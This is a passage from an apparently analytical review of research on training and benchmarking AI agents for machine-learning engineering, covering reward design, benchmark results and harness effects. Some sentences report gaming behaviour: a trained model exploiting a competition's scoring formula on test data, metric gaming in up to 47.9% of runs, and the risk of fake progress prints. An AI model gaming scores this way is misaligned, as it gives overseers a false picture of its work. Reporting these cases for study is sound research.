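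For comparison, if every command in a repair task took one second, eight rollouts of 20 steps would need less than three minutes.

### Grading by degree

A software repair that passes its hidden tests can't earn any more reward, whereas an ML submission is valid as long as its predictions are in the right format, even if they are poor. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, show that training can easily lead to poor but valid submissions. In a text-classification competition, ordinary RL led their model to use a logistic regression that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods did better. In another competition, which asked for the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment, the model stopped using ML and wrote code that searched the test tweets for a good phrase using the competition's own similarity formula.

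Unlike pass-or-fail tests, graded scores let the model learn from a task it never does well, because eight mediocre submissions will rarely score exactly the same. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which magnifies small differences. Suppose eight submissions have accuracies of 0.900, 0.901 and so on up to 0.907. The best one gets an advantage of +1.53, the same as if the scores had run from 0.20 to 0.90 in steps of 0.10. If a new random seed can shift a score by 0.005, the update mostly rewards luck.

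Xiaomi deals with flaky software repair tests by keeping only tasks with stable outcomes. Doing the same for ML engineering would throw out good tasks, because some variation in their outcomes is normal. Averaging eight runs of every script would reduce the noise, but it would increase the time per task from 8.9 hours to 71.

### Synthetic tasks with tiny datasets

Zhou and colleagues, who work at Meta, attacked the cost by shrinking the data. They didn't simply take a sample of each competition's dataset, because that would have changed the test set and made the scores on the human leaderboard useless for comparison. Instead, their system, SandMLE, invents new tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples each. It gives language models four jobs:

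- A "data strategist" reduces a real competition to its structure, moves it to a new subject, and specifies a hidden rule that connects the data to the right answers, with some noise added.
- An "ML developer" writes a program that generates the data. The program also trains several simple baseline models, whose scores set the thresholds for a median result and for bronze, silver and gold medals.
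- An "MLOps engineer" writes the grading script.
- A "technical writer" describes the task without revealing the answers.

In one case, the system turned a competition on identifying animals into one on classifying road damage seen from a moving vehicle. The new task has 147 artificial images, with motion blur that gets worse from frame to frame. Of 1,200 task ideas, 912 passed the automatic checks, and Zhou and colleagues used 848 for training. Average execution time fell more than 13-fold, from 196.17 seconds to 14.31.

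The reward is the sum of points for reaching milestones. A rollout earns up to 0.1 for using the required reasoning format, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median, 0.2 each for reaching bronze and silver, and 0.1 for gold. A valid but poor submission therefore earns about 0.4, and a gold medal earns 1. Milestones also reduce the effect of noise, because two submissions whose scores fall between the same thresholds earn the same reward. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only format and gold medals, the largest model later won three medals on real competitions instead of six.

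They trained three models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family and tested them on MLE-bench-lite, the 22 easiest competitions in MLE-bench, which uses human results to set its medal thresholds. For the imitation baseline, they fine-tuned the same models on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 original competitions.

| Model | Medals: base | Imitation | RL | Imitation, then RL | RL's relative gain over base | RL's relative gain over imitation |
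|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3 (13.6%) | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 5 (22.7%) | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 (18.2%) | 4 (18.2%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) | 25% | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3 (13.6%) | 5 (22.7%) | 6 (27.3%) | 6 (27.3%) | 100% | 20% |

The large relative gains come from one to three extra medals per model, and the results have no error margins. The baseline for the untrained 14B model may also be wrong. The paper lists gold medals on 18.2% of tasks, silver on 4.5% and bronze on 4.5%, which adds up to six medals, but it gives the total as four. If six is correct, RL made that model worse.

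For the second test, Zhou and colleagues used 62 other Kaggle tasks from the MLE-Dojo collection. MLE-Dojo's HumanRank score is roughly the percentage of human competitors that the agent beats. They report results for the two larger models, each in two harnesses. AIDE is a harness that explores alternative programs as branches of a tree.

| Model and harness | Base | Imitation | RL | RL's relative gain over base | RL's relative gain over imitation |
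|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MLE-Dojo's own harness | 9.62 | 0.65 | 12.55 | 30% | 1,831% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIDE | 37.73 | 27.51 | 37.86 | 0.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B, MLE-Dojo's own harness | 29.12 | 7.34 | 38.56 | 32% | 425% |
| Qwen3-30B, AIDE | 25.99 | 28.14 | 28.72 | 11% | 2% |

RL's very large gains over imitation mainly reflect how badly the imitation-trained models did in an unfamiliar harness. Switching to the AIDE harness helped the 14B model far more than any training did. With AIDE, the 30B model won three medals on MLE-bench-lite both before and after RL.

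The only clear improvement on MLE-Dojo is the 30B model's gain of 9.4 points in the native harness. This suggests that practice on tiny artificial datasets can carry over to real ones. But a model can't learn to manage long training runs from SandMLE, because each execution during its RL had to finish within 90 seconds, and Zhou and colleagues excluded rollouts that exceeded the limit from the update. In the MLE-bench test, an execution could take four hours.

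### Rewarding one step at a time

Another way to cut the cost is to keep the real datasets but stop asking for complete rollouts. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *ML-Agent*, first collected 10,000 attempts by GPT-4o-mini at nine ML tasks, and taught the small model Qwen2.5-7B to imitate them. For the RL stage, they took 10,000 intermediate situations from those attempts. In each one, the model chose a single next action and received an immediate reward:

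- −1 for an invalid action or one that caused an error
- 0 for a valid action that didn't edit the code, such as reading a file, and for failures like running out of memory
- for a successful edit, the change in the score divided by the gap between the starting score and the best human score

On ten unseen competitions, the trained model improved on the starting script by 15.9% on average. A version that Liu and colleagues trained on complete rollouts improved on it by only 2.9%. Training on a wider variety of tasks also helped. The gain on unseen competitions was about 3% with three training tasks, 6% with six and 16% with nine.

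But two of the ten competitions account for nearly four-fifths of that average. Their gains were 73% on identifying whales and 52% on cleaning up scanned documents, while the median gain was under 2%. Rewarding single steps also favours actions with immediate benefits. Finding out why a model fails on some of its data may lead to a large improvement three steps later, but that step gets no reward when it is taken.

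*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the single-step method to 134 real competitions. Every execution creates a new training exercise, which is to debug the code if it crashed or improve its score if it worked. To decide which exercises get GPU time, the system multiplies the spread of recent rewards by the room left for improvement. It therefore avoids exercises that the model always fails or has already mastered. A task whose scores vary only because of noise could also rate highly on this measure, although the system caps the spread.

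The results on MLE-bench-lite are the strongest of these studies. Over three evaluation runs, the share of competitions in which the model won a medal rose from 27.3% to 51.5% (from about 6 of the 22 to 11). Plain GRPO with the same number of updates reached 34.9%, slightly below the 36.4% from imitating 14,000 samples from the full method's training attempts. Most of the gain therefore depended on choosing good exercises, not on applying RL to ML tasks alone.

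Medal rates are not a fair way to rank AceGRPO against SandMLE. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won medals on 60.6% of the 22 competitions in the AceGRPO tests and on 31.8% in the SandMLE tests. The harness and other test conditions evidently matter as much as anything either team did to its model.

### Fast code and slow code

When many programs run in parallel, the quick ones finish first, and this can distort what the model learns. Suppose one group of machines runs 10-second scripts and another runs 100-second scripts. In any period, the first group sends back ten times as many results, so fast methods have ten times as much influence on the updates, even if the slow ones score better.

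Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each script's contribution by its running time relative to the batch average. With the correction, their model kept exploring slower but better methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The average running time of its scripts still tended to fall during training.

They also gave partial credit for scripts that crashed. A separate copy of the model added print statements to each script to mark stages such as loading the data and training the model. This copy was kept out of the training, because otherwise the model could have learned to print "loaded data" without loading anything. A complete failure scored −10, and each stage reached added 0.1. A valid submission received its actual competition score.

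Using this method, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 12 MLE-bench competitions. They chose competitions where the untrained model could produce at least one valid submission in 128 attempts. They report that the trained model did 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet running in AIDE. In their results table, it beat Claude on nine of the 12 tasks, including one where Claude had no valid submission.

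| Competition (measure) | Qwen2.5-3B in AIDE | Qwen2.5-3B after RL | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying leaves (error, lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.124 | 0.436 |
| Finding phrases in tweets (higher is better) | 0.027 | 0.596 | 0.448 |
| Matching patent phrases (higher is better) | 0.065 | 0.527 | 0.805 |

This result gives very little evidence about whether RL makes a model a better ML engineer. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the small model for each competition, usually for one to three days on eight GPUs, with the score on the test data as the reward. They then took the best of 128 submissions to that same competition. In effect, RL was a search for a good solution to one problem. They leave generalization to new tasks for future work.

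A follow-up treats speed quite differently. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, charge each script for the time it uses:

$$\tilde{r} = r - \hat{\rho}\,\delta$$

Here *r* is the score, *δ* is the running time, and *ρ̂* is an estimate of how much reward the agent could earn per second. If *ρ̂* is 0.01, a five-second script that scores 0.80 gets a reward of 0.75, and a 13-second script that scores 0.85 gets 0.72. A script that crashed on its first line would otherwise lose almost nothing for running time, so Tian and Yang count every failure as running for the full time limit and add a penalty. Within a fixed time budget, their method averaged 19.2% better than ordinary RL on MLE-bench-lite, excluding the best and worst tasks.

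The two papers correct for time in opposite directions, and both could be right. A researcher with a week of GPU time wants the method that performs best even if it is slow, while one who needs to run many quick experiments doesn't. Models trained on unit tests rarely have to choose between speed and performance, so coding RL gives them little practice at it.

### Learning the format

The models in these studies may have improved partly by learning a required format rather than by getting better at ML, as with SWE-RL's gain on repair tasks.

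In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) built a system that generated 555 ML tasks in the format of MLGym, a benchmark in which agents improve existing ML code. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 17,000 successful attempts by GPT-5, so the models were trained by imitation alone, without reinforcement learning. Scores on MLGym rose by 5.7% for the 4B model, 9.1% for the 8B and 5.9% for the 14B. The 8B model's average rose from 0.892 to 0.973, with standard deviations of 0.037 and 0.066 over three evaluation runs, so the gain is not much larger than the variation between runs.

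They concede that familiarity with MLGym's format may have contributed, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation because the models also improved on benchmarks with different set-ups. On MLAgentBench, the 14B model's average rose from 0.126 to 0.420. This is reasonable evidence that the models learned more than the format, though what they learned may include other general habits. The untrained models often repeated the same ineffective edits until they ran out of turns, while the trained ones mostly escaped such loops, which is just as useful in software repair.

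We can roughly estimate how much of the gains in the RL studies could come from more valid submissions alone. Before training, the AceGRPO model made valid submissions in 84.8% of competitions and won medals in 27.3%, or about a third of those with valid submissions. If training had only raised valid submissions to 100%, and the same proportion had won medals, the medal rate would have reached 32%, accounting for 5 of the 24 percentage points gained. By the same calculation, more valid submissions would explain nearly half of the three extra medals won by SandMLE's 30B model. Both estimates are probably too high, since the competitions without a valid submission were likely harder.

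### No equal training on code

To find out what RL on code doesn't teach, researchers would need to train one copy of a model with RL on ML tasks and another with the same amount of RL on code, then test both on ML engineering. The main experiments in these six papers don't make this comparison.

| Study | Starting model | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Larger prompted models; versions without parts of the method |
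| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Larger prompted models; other harnesses |
| *AceGRPO* | Qwen3-30B | Base model; imitation; plain GRPO on ML tasks |
| *ML-AutoResearch* | Qwen3, three main sizes | Base models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3, three sizes | Base models; imitation on ML tasks |
| Tian and Yang | Qwen3.5-4B | Ordinary RL on the same ML tasks |

Without the code-trained copy for comparison, a large gain from ML training does not show how much coding RL would have helped. The AceGRPO model rose from 27% to 51% with ML training. An equal amount of coding RL might have taken it to 30%, which would mean that coding teaches little ML engineering, or to 48%, which would mean that it teaches nearly as much as ML training does. Surge AI found that office training improved software repair, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

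Another weakness is that the papers don't establish how much coding RL their starting models had already received, and most of the models are small. If a model has had little coding RL, its gain from ML training doesn't show what coding RL fails to teach. A better test would give the same ML training to an ordinary model and a heavily code-trained one. If the training added 24 points to the ordinary model and only 5 to the code-trained one, coding RL had probably already taught most of the same skills.

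The best evidence that coding RL misses a skill comes from the AceGRPO results. In the 12-hour competitions, the untrained model largely stopped improving within six hours, while the trained one kept winning more medals until the end. Software repair ends when the tests pass, so it offers no obvious practice at continuing to improve a solution over many hours. This evidence is only suggestive, since a copy of the model trained on code might also have kept improving.

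Researchers who run the missing comparison will also have to decide whether to give both copies of the model the same number of rollouts or the same execution time. With equal rollouts, the ML-trained copy would use far more GPU time. With equal execution time, at 200 seconds a step for ML and one second for code, the code-trained copy could attempt 200 tasks for every ML task, ignoring the time the models spend writing. Coding RL could then improve ML engineering more for the same execution time, even if each coding task helped only a hundredth as much as an ML task.

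## Do better coding models also do better on ML tasks with a number to improve?

Models that build better software usually also rank higher on ML tasks with a score to improve. But the gaps between models vary greatly by task type, and changing the harness can reverse the order of two models. Because almost all of this evidence comes from released models, it can't show how much of the ML improvement came from coding RL.

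### Kaggle medals and speed records

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used test of score-climbing, turns 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. An agent receives the competition's description and data, and has 24 hours on a machine with one GPU. It can check that its predictions file is in a valid format, but it has to estimate its own score using data it holds back. It wins a medal if its predictions would have earned one on the human leaderboard. A bronze requires finishing in the top 40% of a competition with fewer than 250 teams, or the top 10% of one with 1,000 or more.

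The human comparison is demanding, since only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different competitions. But it somewhat favours the agents, because they can use methods that didn't exist when many of the contestants took part.

In the original results, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, earning a medal in 16.9% of competitions with the AIDE harness. A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported 43.56% on the same 75 competitions. Results from 2026 are harder to compare with these. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports 85.71%, but that is six medals in seven selected competitions, with one run of each. *Praxist* (2026) covers all 75 but doesn't compare its results with the public leaderboard, where entries are averages over several runs under different conditions.

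A medal also doesn't prove that an agent is good at training large models. In the original tests, GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two. Chan and colleagues looked through several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU.

The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to the work of an AI developer. Its participants compete to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time on eight GPUs. Between June 2024 and May 2025, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from the successive records. The agent receives the code for one record and has to match the speed of the next, sometimes with a hint in the form of pseudocode, a description or a short mock paper. Its score is the fraction of the human speedup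 that it recovers:

$$\text{FSR} = \frac{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{agent}}}{t_{\text{old}} - t_{\text{new}}}$$

If the old record is 300 seconds and the new one is 240, an agent that reaches 270 scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues found that agents struggled to match the human records even when the hints explained the improvement in detail. They tested four models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their results are an early baseline and don't show what current models can do. Still, few ML research engineering tasks are closer to ordinary coding than implementing a known improvement from pseudocode.

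### Training another language model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do post-training, the stage that turns a newly pretrained model into a useful assistant. The agent gets a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and 10 hours on one H100 GPU, but no starter code or training data. The test uses four base models and seven target benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding, function calling, creative writing and health advice.

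The human reference is the official version of each small model, which its developer post-trained with far more computing power. The overall score is an average that weights each target in inverse proportion to the gap between the base and official models, so the share of the overall gap that an agent closes is the average of the shares it closes on the seven targets. On Rank and colleagues' figures, the base models score 7.5 and the official ones 51.1, so Claude Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap with its score of 23.2.

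Some of that progress comes from learning to answer in the right format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, the base models average 8.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. An agent that taught them only to guess in the correct format would close about 60% of the gap on GPQA. Giving the base models a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raises their overall score from 7.5 to 18.1. Only five of the agent configurations scored higher.

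*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives scores for newer agents on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. The untrained model scores 4.5 and the official version scores 44.8.

| Agent model | Harness | Base models | Score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | All four | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | All four | 17.1 | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex CLI | All four | 21.4 | 32% |
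| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | All four | 23.2 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | Qwen3-4B only | 27.5 | 57% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | Qwen3-4B only | 30.3 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | Qwen3-4B only | 30.8 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | Qwen3-4B only | 36.5 | 79% |

Qwen3-4B may be easier to improve than the other three models, so the jump in the middle of the table probably exaggerates the progress. On Qwen3-4B alone, though, GPT-5.6 Sol is clearly ahead of GPT-5.5. Its strengths are uneven. It trained the model to 93.5% on function calling, where the official version scores 84%, but only to 13.6% on creative writing, compared with 49.2% for the official version. An agent that trains for one target at a time has an advantage over developers who need a single model to handle every task.

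Individual runs can still go badly. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude Fable 5 trained a smaller Qwen model. The best coding run raised the model to 54.3% on HumanEval, compared with 32.0% for Opus 4.6. In one run on competition mathematics, the agent spent about 72% of its time investigating slow training, which left 83 minutes for training and evaluation. The score didn't reliably improve.

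The newest results are better. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) compares 11 agents with strong human-made systems on six AI development tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code beat the human baseline on five and roughly matched it on the sixth, post-training. In the pretraining task, the model it trained reached a perplexity of 12.77, compared with 14.17 for the human baseline, OLMo 2. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. On the benchmark's overall index, Opus 5.5 scored 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. The best current agents can clearly do a lot of the work of improving a score, whether or not coding RL taught them to.

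### Research problems and research code

Kaggle competitions come with clean data and a well-tested grading procedure, but research code often has neither. So several benchmarks use harder problems, including some from published papers.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench from seven hand-made research engineering problems, which it also gave to human experts at several time budgets. This makes for a fairer comparison than a leaderboard, where a human entry may represent two days of work or two months. However, RE-Bench takes a lot of time and computing power to run. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists its requirements as 8 to 32 hours and 640 GB of GPU memory. The benchmark is also narrow, since six of its seven tasks involve language modelling, according to *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025).

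Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from seven research competitions at ML conferences. They set the supplied baseline's score at 0 and the top human entry's at 100. The best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model from late 2024, scored 9.3. Giving GPT-4o ideas from successful human entries lowered its score from 5.4 to 3.5, which suggests that it wasn't limited by a lack of ideas.

Garikaparthi and colleagues tested this more directly with newer models. Each of their five tasks comes from a prominent 2025 paper. The agent receives the paper's code, data and baseline methods, but not its new method. A GPT-5 agent attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best supplied baseline in 1 of the 15 attempts. In that attempt, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, it scored 0.589, above the published method's 0.463.

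ResearchGym divides the other scores by the published method's result, so an agent can score close to 1 without improving on the baseline it started with. On a continual-learning task, the agent's best attempt scored 0.94, but the baseline scores about 0.99 on the same scale.

In a further test, the agent received a short description of the missing method's main idea but still didn't beat the baselines. On a reinforcement-learning task, its plan described the idea correctly, but its code for generating artificial training data never produced any. The agent scored 71, while the published method scores about 4,100. In another attempt at the same task, the agent sent more than 55 messages to monitor a stalled job without noticing that the output never changed.

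These are failures of checking and debugging, so coding RL might help with them. In Surge AI's experiment, coding RL seemed to make a model more careful about testing its own work, a habit that could have revealed the empty data generator. Garikaparthi and colleagues also found that agents kept proposing slight variations on one idea, and careful testing would help less with that. In more than 20 runs on the continual-learning task, every method followed the same basic recipe.

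*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) has a lower bar for success. It uses 48 papers with public code, and an agent succeeds if it improves on the paper's published result by any amount. GPT-5 succeeded in 9.4% of its six-hour runs in a plain harness and 33.9% in a harness that searches through alternative solutions. With 12 hours per run, its success rate in the search harness was 49.0%.

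An agent can succeed on this benchmark without making much progress, because any improvement counts. Even one that merely reproduced the published method could succeed with a lucky random seed. In every configuration, the five most improved tasks accounted for 58% to 98% of the total improvement, and in six of the eight configurations the median task showed no improvement. The longer runs left time for only two attempts per task instead of four. Each attempt was more reliable, but the share of tasks GPT-5 solved at least once fell slightly, from 62.5% to 56.2%.

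### How much the harness matters

Changing the harness can affect an ML score more than moving to a new generation of model. The table gives the share of successful runs or competitions won for MLE-bench and DeltaML-Bench, and the overall score for PostTrainBench.

| Benchmark | Model | General or plain harness | Specialised or developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | GPT-4o | 0.8 (MLAB), 4.4 (OpenHands) | 8.7 (AIDE) |
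| PostTrainBench | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 7.7 (OpenCode) | 19.7 (Codex CLI) |
| PostTrainBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 14.9 (OpenCode) | 18.1 (Gemini CLI) |
| PostTrainBench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.3 (OpenCode) | 17.1 (Claude Code) |
| DeltaML-Bench, 6 hours | GPT-5 | 9.4 | 33.9 |
| DeltaML-Bench, 6 hours | Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.5 | 30.2 |
| DeltaML-Bench, 12 hours | GPT-5 | 15.6 | 49.0 |
| DeltaML-Bench, 12 hours | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.9 | 19.8 |

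On DeltaML-Bench at 12 hours, Claude Sonnet 4 leads GPT-5 by 7 points in the plain harness, but GPT-5 leads by 29 points in the search harness. Moukpe and colleagues developed both the benchmark and the search harness, so an outside test would be useful. They also flagged gaming of the metric in up to 47.9% of runs in the plain harness.

Part of the explanation is that agents stop too soon. In the MLE-bench tests, MLAB and OpenHands sometimes ended a run within minutes, although they had instructions to use the full 24 hours. AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until time ran out. This made up for a lack of persistence, which a model has little reason to learn from training on software repair.

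But in DeltaML-Bench's six-hour setting, GPT-5 used an average of 4.2 hours in the plain harness and 2.4 in the search harness, so the search harness's advantage didn't simply come from more time. The search harness also keeps promising solutions, returns to earlier ones and analyses failures, and Moukpe and colleagues didn't test which of these features helped.

On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max barely improved the base models when run in the OpenCode harness, but it did well in OpenAI's own harness. It may have learned behaviors in training that depend on particular tools. If so, coding RL could improve a model's ML work in one harness and barely help in another.

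### Do the rankings and gaps carry over?

The most direct comparison would have one outside tester run the same models on software repair and ML work in the same harness. The ML benchmarks above don't include software-repair scores, and conclusions drawn from combining different testers' results are shaky. For example, *Before They Can Solve* (2026) lists Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified as 71.3%. On PostTrainBench, the same model scored 7.2, slightly below the untrained baseline of 7.5. The harness may explain that low score, because Kimi ran in OpenCode, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max also gained almost nothing.

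RLE-Bench comes closer to a fair comparison, although its software tasks involve building new code rather than repairing old code. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RLE-Bench*, tested 11 models on 51 robot-engineering tasks in simulation. Three groups of tasks are useful here:

- *Building robot software.* The agent writes reusable functions for perception and control, plus a manual. Five fresh agents then use these to attempt a kitchen task that the first agent never saw.
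- *Training humanoid controllers.* The agent has four hours and one GPU to train a neural network that makes a simulated robot follow recorded movements, such as a dance.
- *Training robot policies.* The agent writes a program that trains a model to choose a robot's actions, using recorded demonstrations. The testers then retrain it from scratch and measure how often the robot succeeds.

Nine of the models ran in one of two harnesses, which allows comparisons within each.

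| Model | Harness | Building robot software | Training humanoid controllers | Training robot policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 74.6 | 77.6 | 65.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 55.9 | 76.8 | 63.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Code | 19.4 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 16.8 | 33.6 | 57.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 9.0 | 58.0 | 48.4 |
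| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 86.2 | 78.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 41.4 | 64.0 | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex CLI | 15.4 | 13.2 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex CLI | 8.7 | 24.1 | 16.4 |

Within each harness, the models rank in nearly the same order on software tasks as on both kinds of training tasks. The only difference is that two neighbouring models swap places in three of the four comparisons.

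A large lead in coding often comes with a modest lead in ML work, if we take the score for building software as the measure of coding ability. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 58 points at building software but by only 8 at training robot policies. GPT-6 Astra scores more than twice as high as GPT-5.6 Sol at building software but only about a fifth higher at each kind of training.

The narrower gaps could have other causes. The three groups use different scoring rules, so a point in one isn't worth the same as a point in another. Each score comes from a single selected run per task. Ma and colleagues also attribute much of the leaders' advantage to better interpretation of camera images, which matters more for the kitchen software than for policy training. RLE-Bench has no human scores, so a score in the sixties could be close to what an expert would achieve in four hours or far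 below it.

The policy-training tasks also show that an agent can become very good at raising a score it can measure during development without producing a model that works under new conditions. Agents could test their policies during development, and in 29 of 36 sessions the final version beat the first one they tested. The official scores were within 5 points of the development scores when the final evaluation used the same kinds of tasks, but they were 19 points lower in one simulator and 41 in the other when it added disturbances that the agents had never seen. Several agents invented their own disturbances to prepare for this, but none closed the gap.

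### Why the scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. A general factor is a single underlying quantity that would explain this pattern, much as general intelligence is meant to explain why people's scores on different mental tests are correlated.

We can check for one in Ma and colleagues' results, which cover nine groups of tasks. Across the 11 models, the average correlation between two groups is 0.68. With nine groups, a single factor would then account for at least

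$$\frac{1 + 8 \times 0.68}{9} \approx 72\%$$

of the variation in standardised scores. Building robot software has a correlation of 0.69 with training humanoid controllers and 0.66 with training robot policies. The two kinds of training have a correlation of 0.71 with each other, hardly more than either has with software. In this small set of models, ML training doesn't look like a separate skill. These figures are rough, since 11 models are few, several come from the same developer, and the models ran in four different harnesses.

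A general factor describes how scores vary together, but not why. Suppose that *g* is the ability a model gets from pretraining, *c* is what coding RL adds to its coding, and *m* is what direct practice at ML tasks adds to its ML work. A simple model of the two scores is:

$$\text{Coding} = g + c \qquad \text{ML} = \lambda g + \beta c + m$$

Here *λ* is how much general ability helps with ML work, and *β* is the transfer from coding RL. If *g* is unrelated to the other two quantities, the covariance of the scores (how strongly they rise and fall together) has three parts:

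$$\text{Cov}(\text{Coding}, \text{ML}) = \lambda\,\text{Var}(g) + \beta\,\text{Var}(c) + \text{Cov}(c, m)$$

The first part comes from pretraining, which improves both skills. The second is transfer from coding RL to ML tasks. The third appears when developers who do a lot of coding RL also train more on ML tasks. Comparing released models measures only the total of all three.

Pretraining seems to account for much of the difference between coding models. *Before They Can Solve* measured how well ten base models predicted the decisive steps in coding agents' work. Their ranking on this measure closely matched their ranking on SWE-bench Verified after post-training, with a rank correlation of 0.964 (1 would be a perfect match). Coding RL could still add a lot, since raising every model's score by 30 points would leave the ranking unchanged.

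Developers can also train models specifically on ML tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces post-training tasks in bulk, so developers can collect agents' attempts and use them as training data.

To estimate *β*, we need models that share pretraining but differ in their amount of coding practice. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex, a variant specialised for coding, roughly meet this requirement. Rank and colleagues ran both on PostTrainBench in Codex CLI, three times each. The general model scored 21.4 and the coding model 17.2. The coding model's average was lower on six of the seven targets, including the coding target. The overall difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, but with so few runs it could still be due to chance.

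Newer Codex models didn't do better either. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 17.8 at its high reasoning setting, although OpenAI presented each release as an advance in coding. On ResearchGym, however, GPT-5.2 Codex averaged 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the general model GPT-5, but it was a newer model, ran in a different harness and had twice the time and money.

If the PostTrainBench difference is real, extra specialisation in coding may have made the model worse at something post-training requires. An agent that trains a small model to answer health questions or write creatively has to judge which training examples are good, and practice at passing unit tests does not reward that judgment.

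## Can coding-trained models implement and replicate research from a paper?

Coding agents can now rerun the code behind a published paper almost every time, but they are less reliable when the code is missing and they have to work out what the authors did. Papers leave out settings, failed attempts and small decisions. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the description fits many possible experiments, only some of which test the paper's claim. Software repair tasks are less underspecified because hidden tests determine what counts as a fix.

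### Running the authors' code

Each of the 270 tasks in *CORE-Bench* (2024) gives an agent the code and data from one of 90 published papers in computer science, social science or medicine. The agent has to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results, and a program checks the answers against known values. At the hardest level, the agent gets the project's README file but no other instructions for running the code.

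In 2024, the benchmark's own agent solved 60% of the tasks at the easiest level. At the hardest level, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported scores of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5, both using the CORE-Agent harness.

By June 2026, even the hardest level could no longer distinguish between the best agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' logs for that level's 45 tasks and found 15 errors, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as files that already contained the result. The researchers then built a corrected version with 39 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that three models solved in different harnesses, with slightly different reasoning settings.

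| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Much of the rise since 2025 is not due to better models. GPT-5 scored 26.7% in CORE-Agent and 84.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI on the corrected tasks. The change of harness and the corrections account for the whole difference.

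Newer models improved a little within Codex CLI. GPT-5 solved 33 of the 39 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 37, and the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex solved 38. Of 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, GPT-5.2 solved all 19 and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 17. In total, GPT-5.2 solved 56 of the 58 tasks and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 55. Specialising in coding made no visible difference, but both models scored too close to the maximum for a large difference to show.

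CORE-Bench tasks are close to ordinary software work. An agent mostly has to install the right packages, get the scripts running and find the right number in the output. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that the benchmark draws on projects from Code Ocean, a site for runnable research code, and so favours projects that were already reproducible. Even so, computing the wrong quantity accounted for 18 of the 56 failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, although 14 of those 18 came from the CORE-Agent harness.

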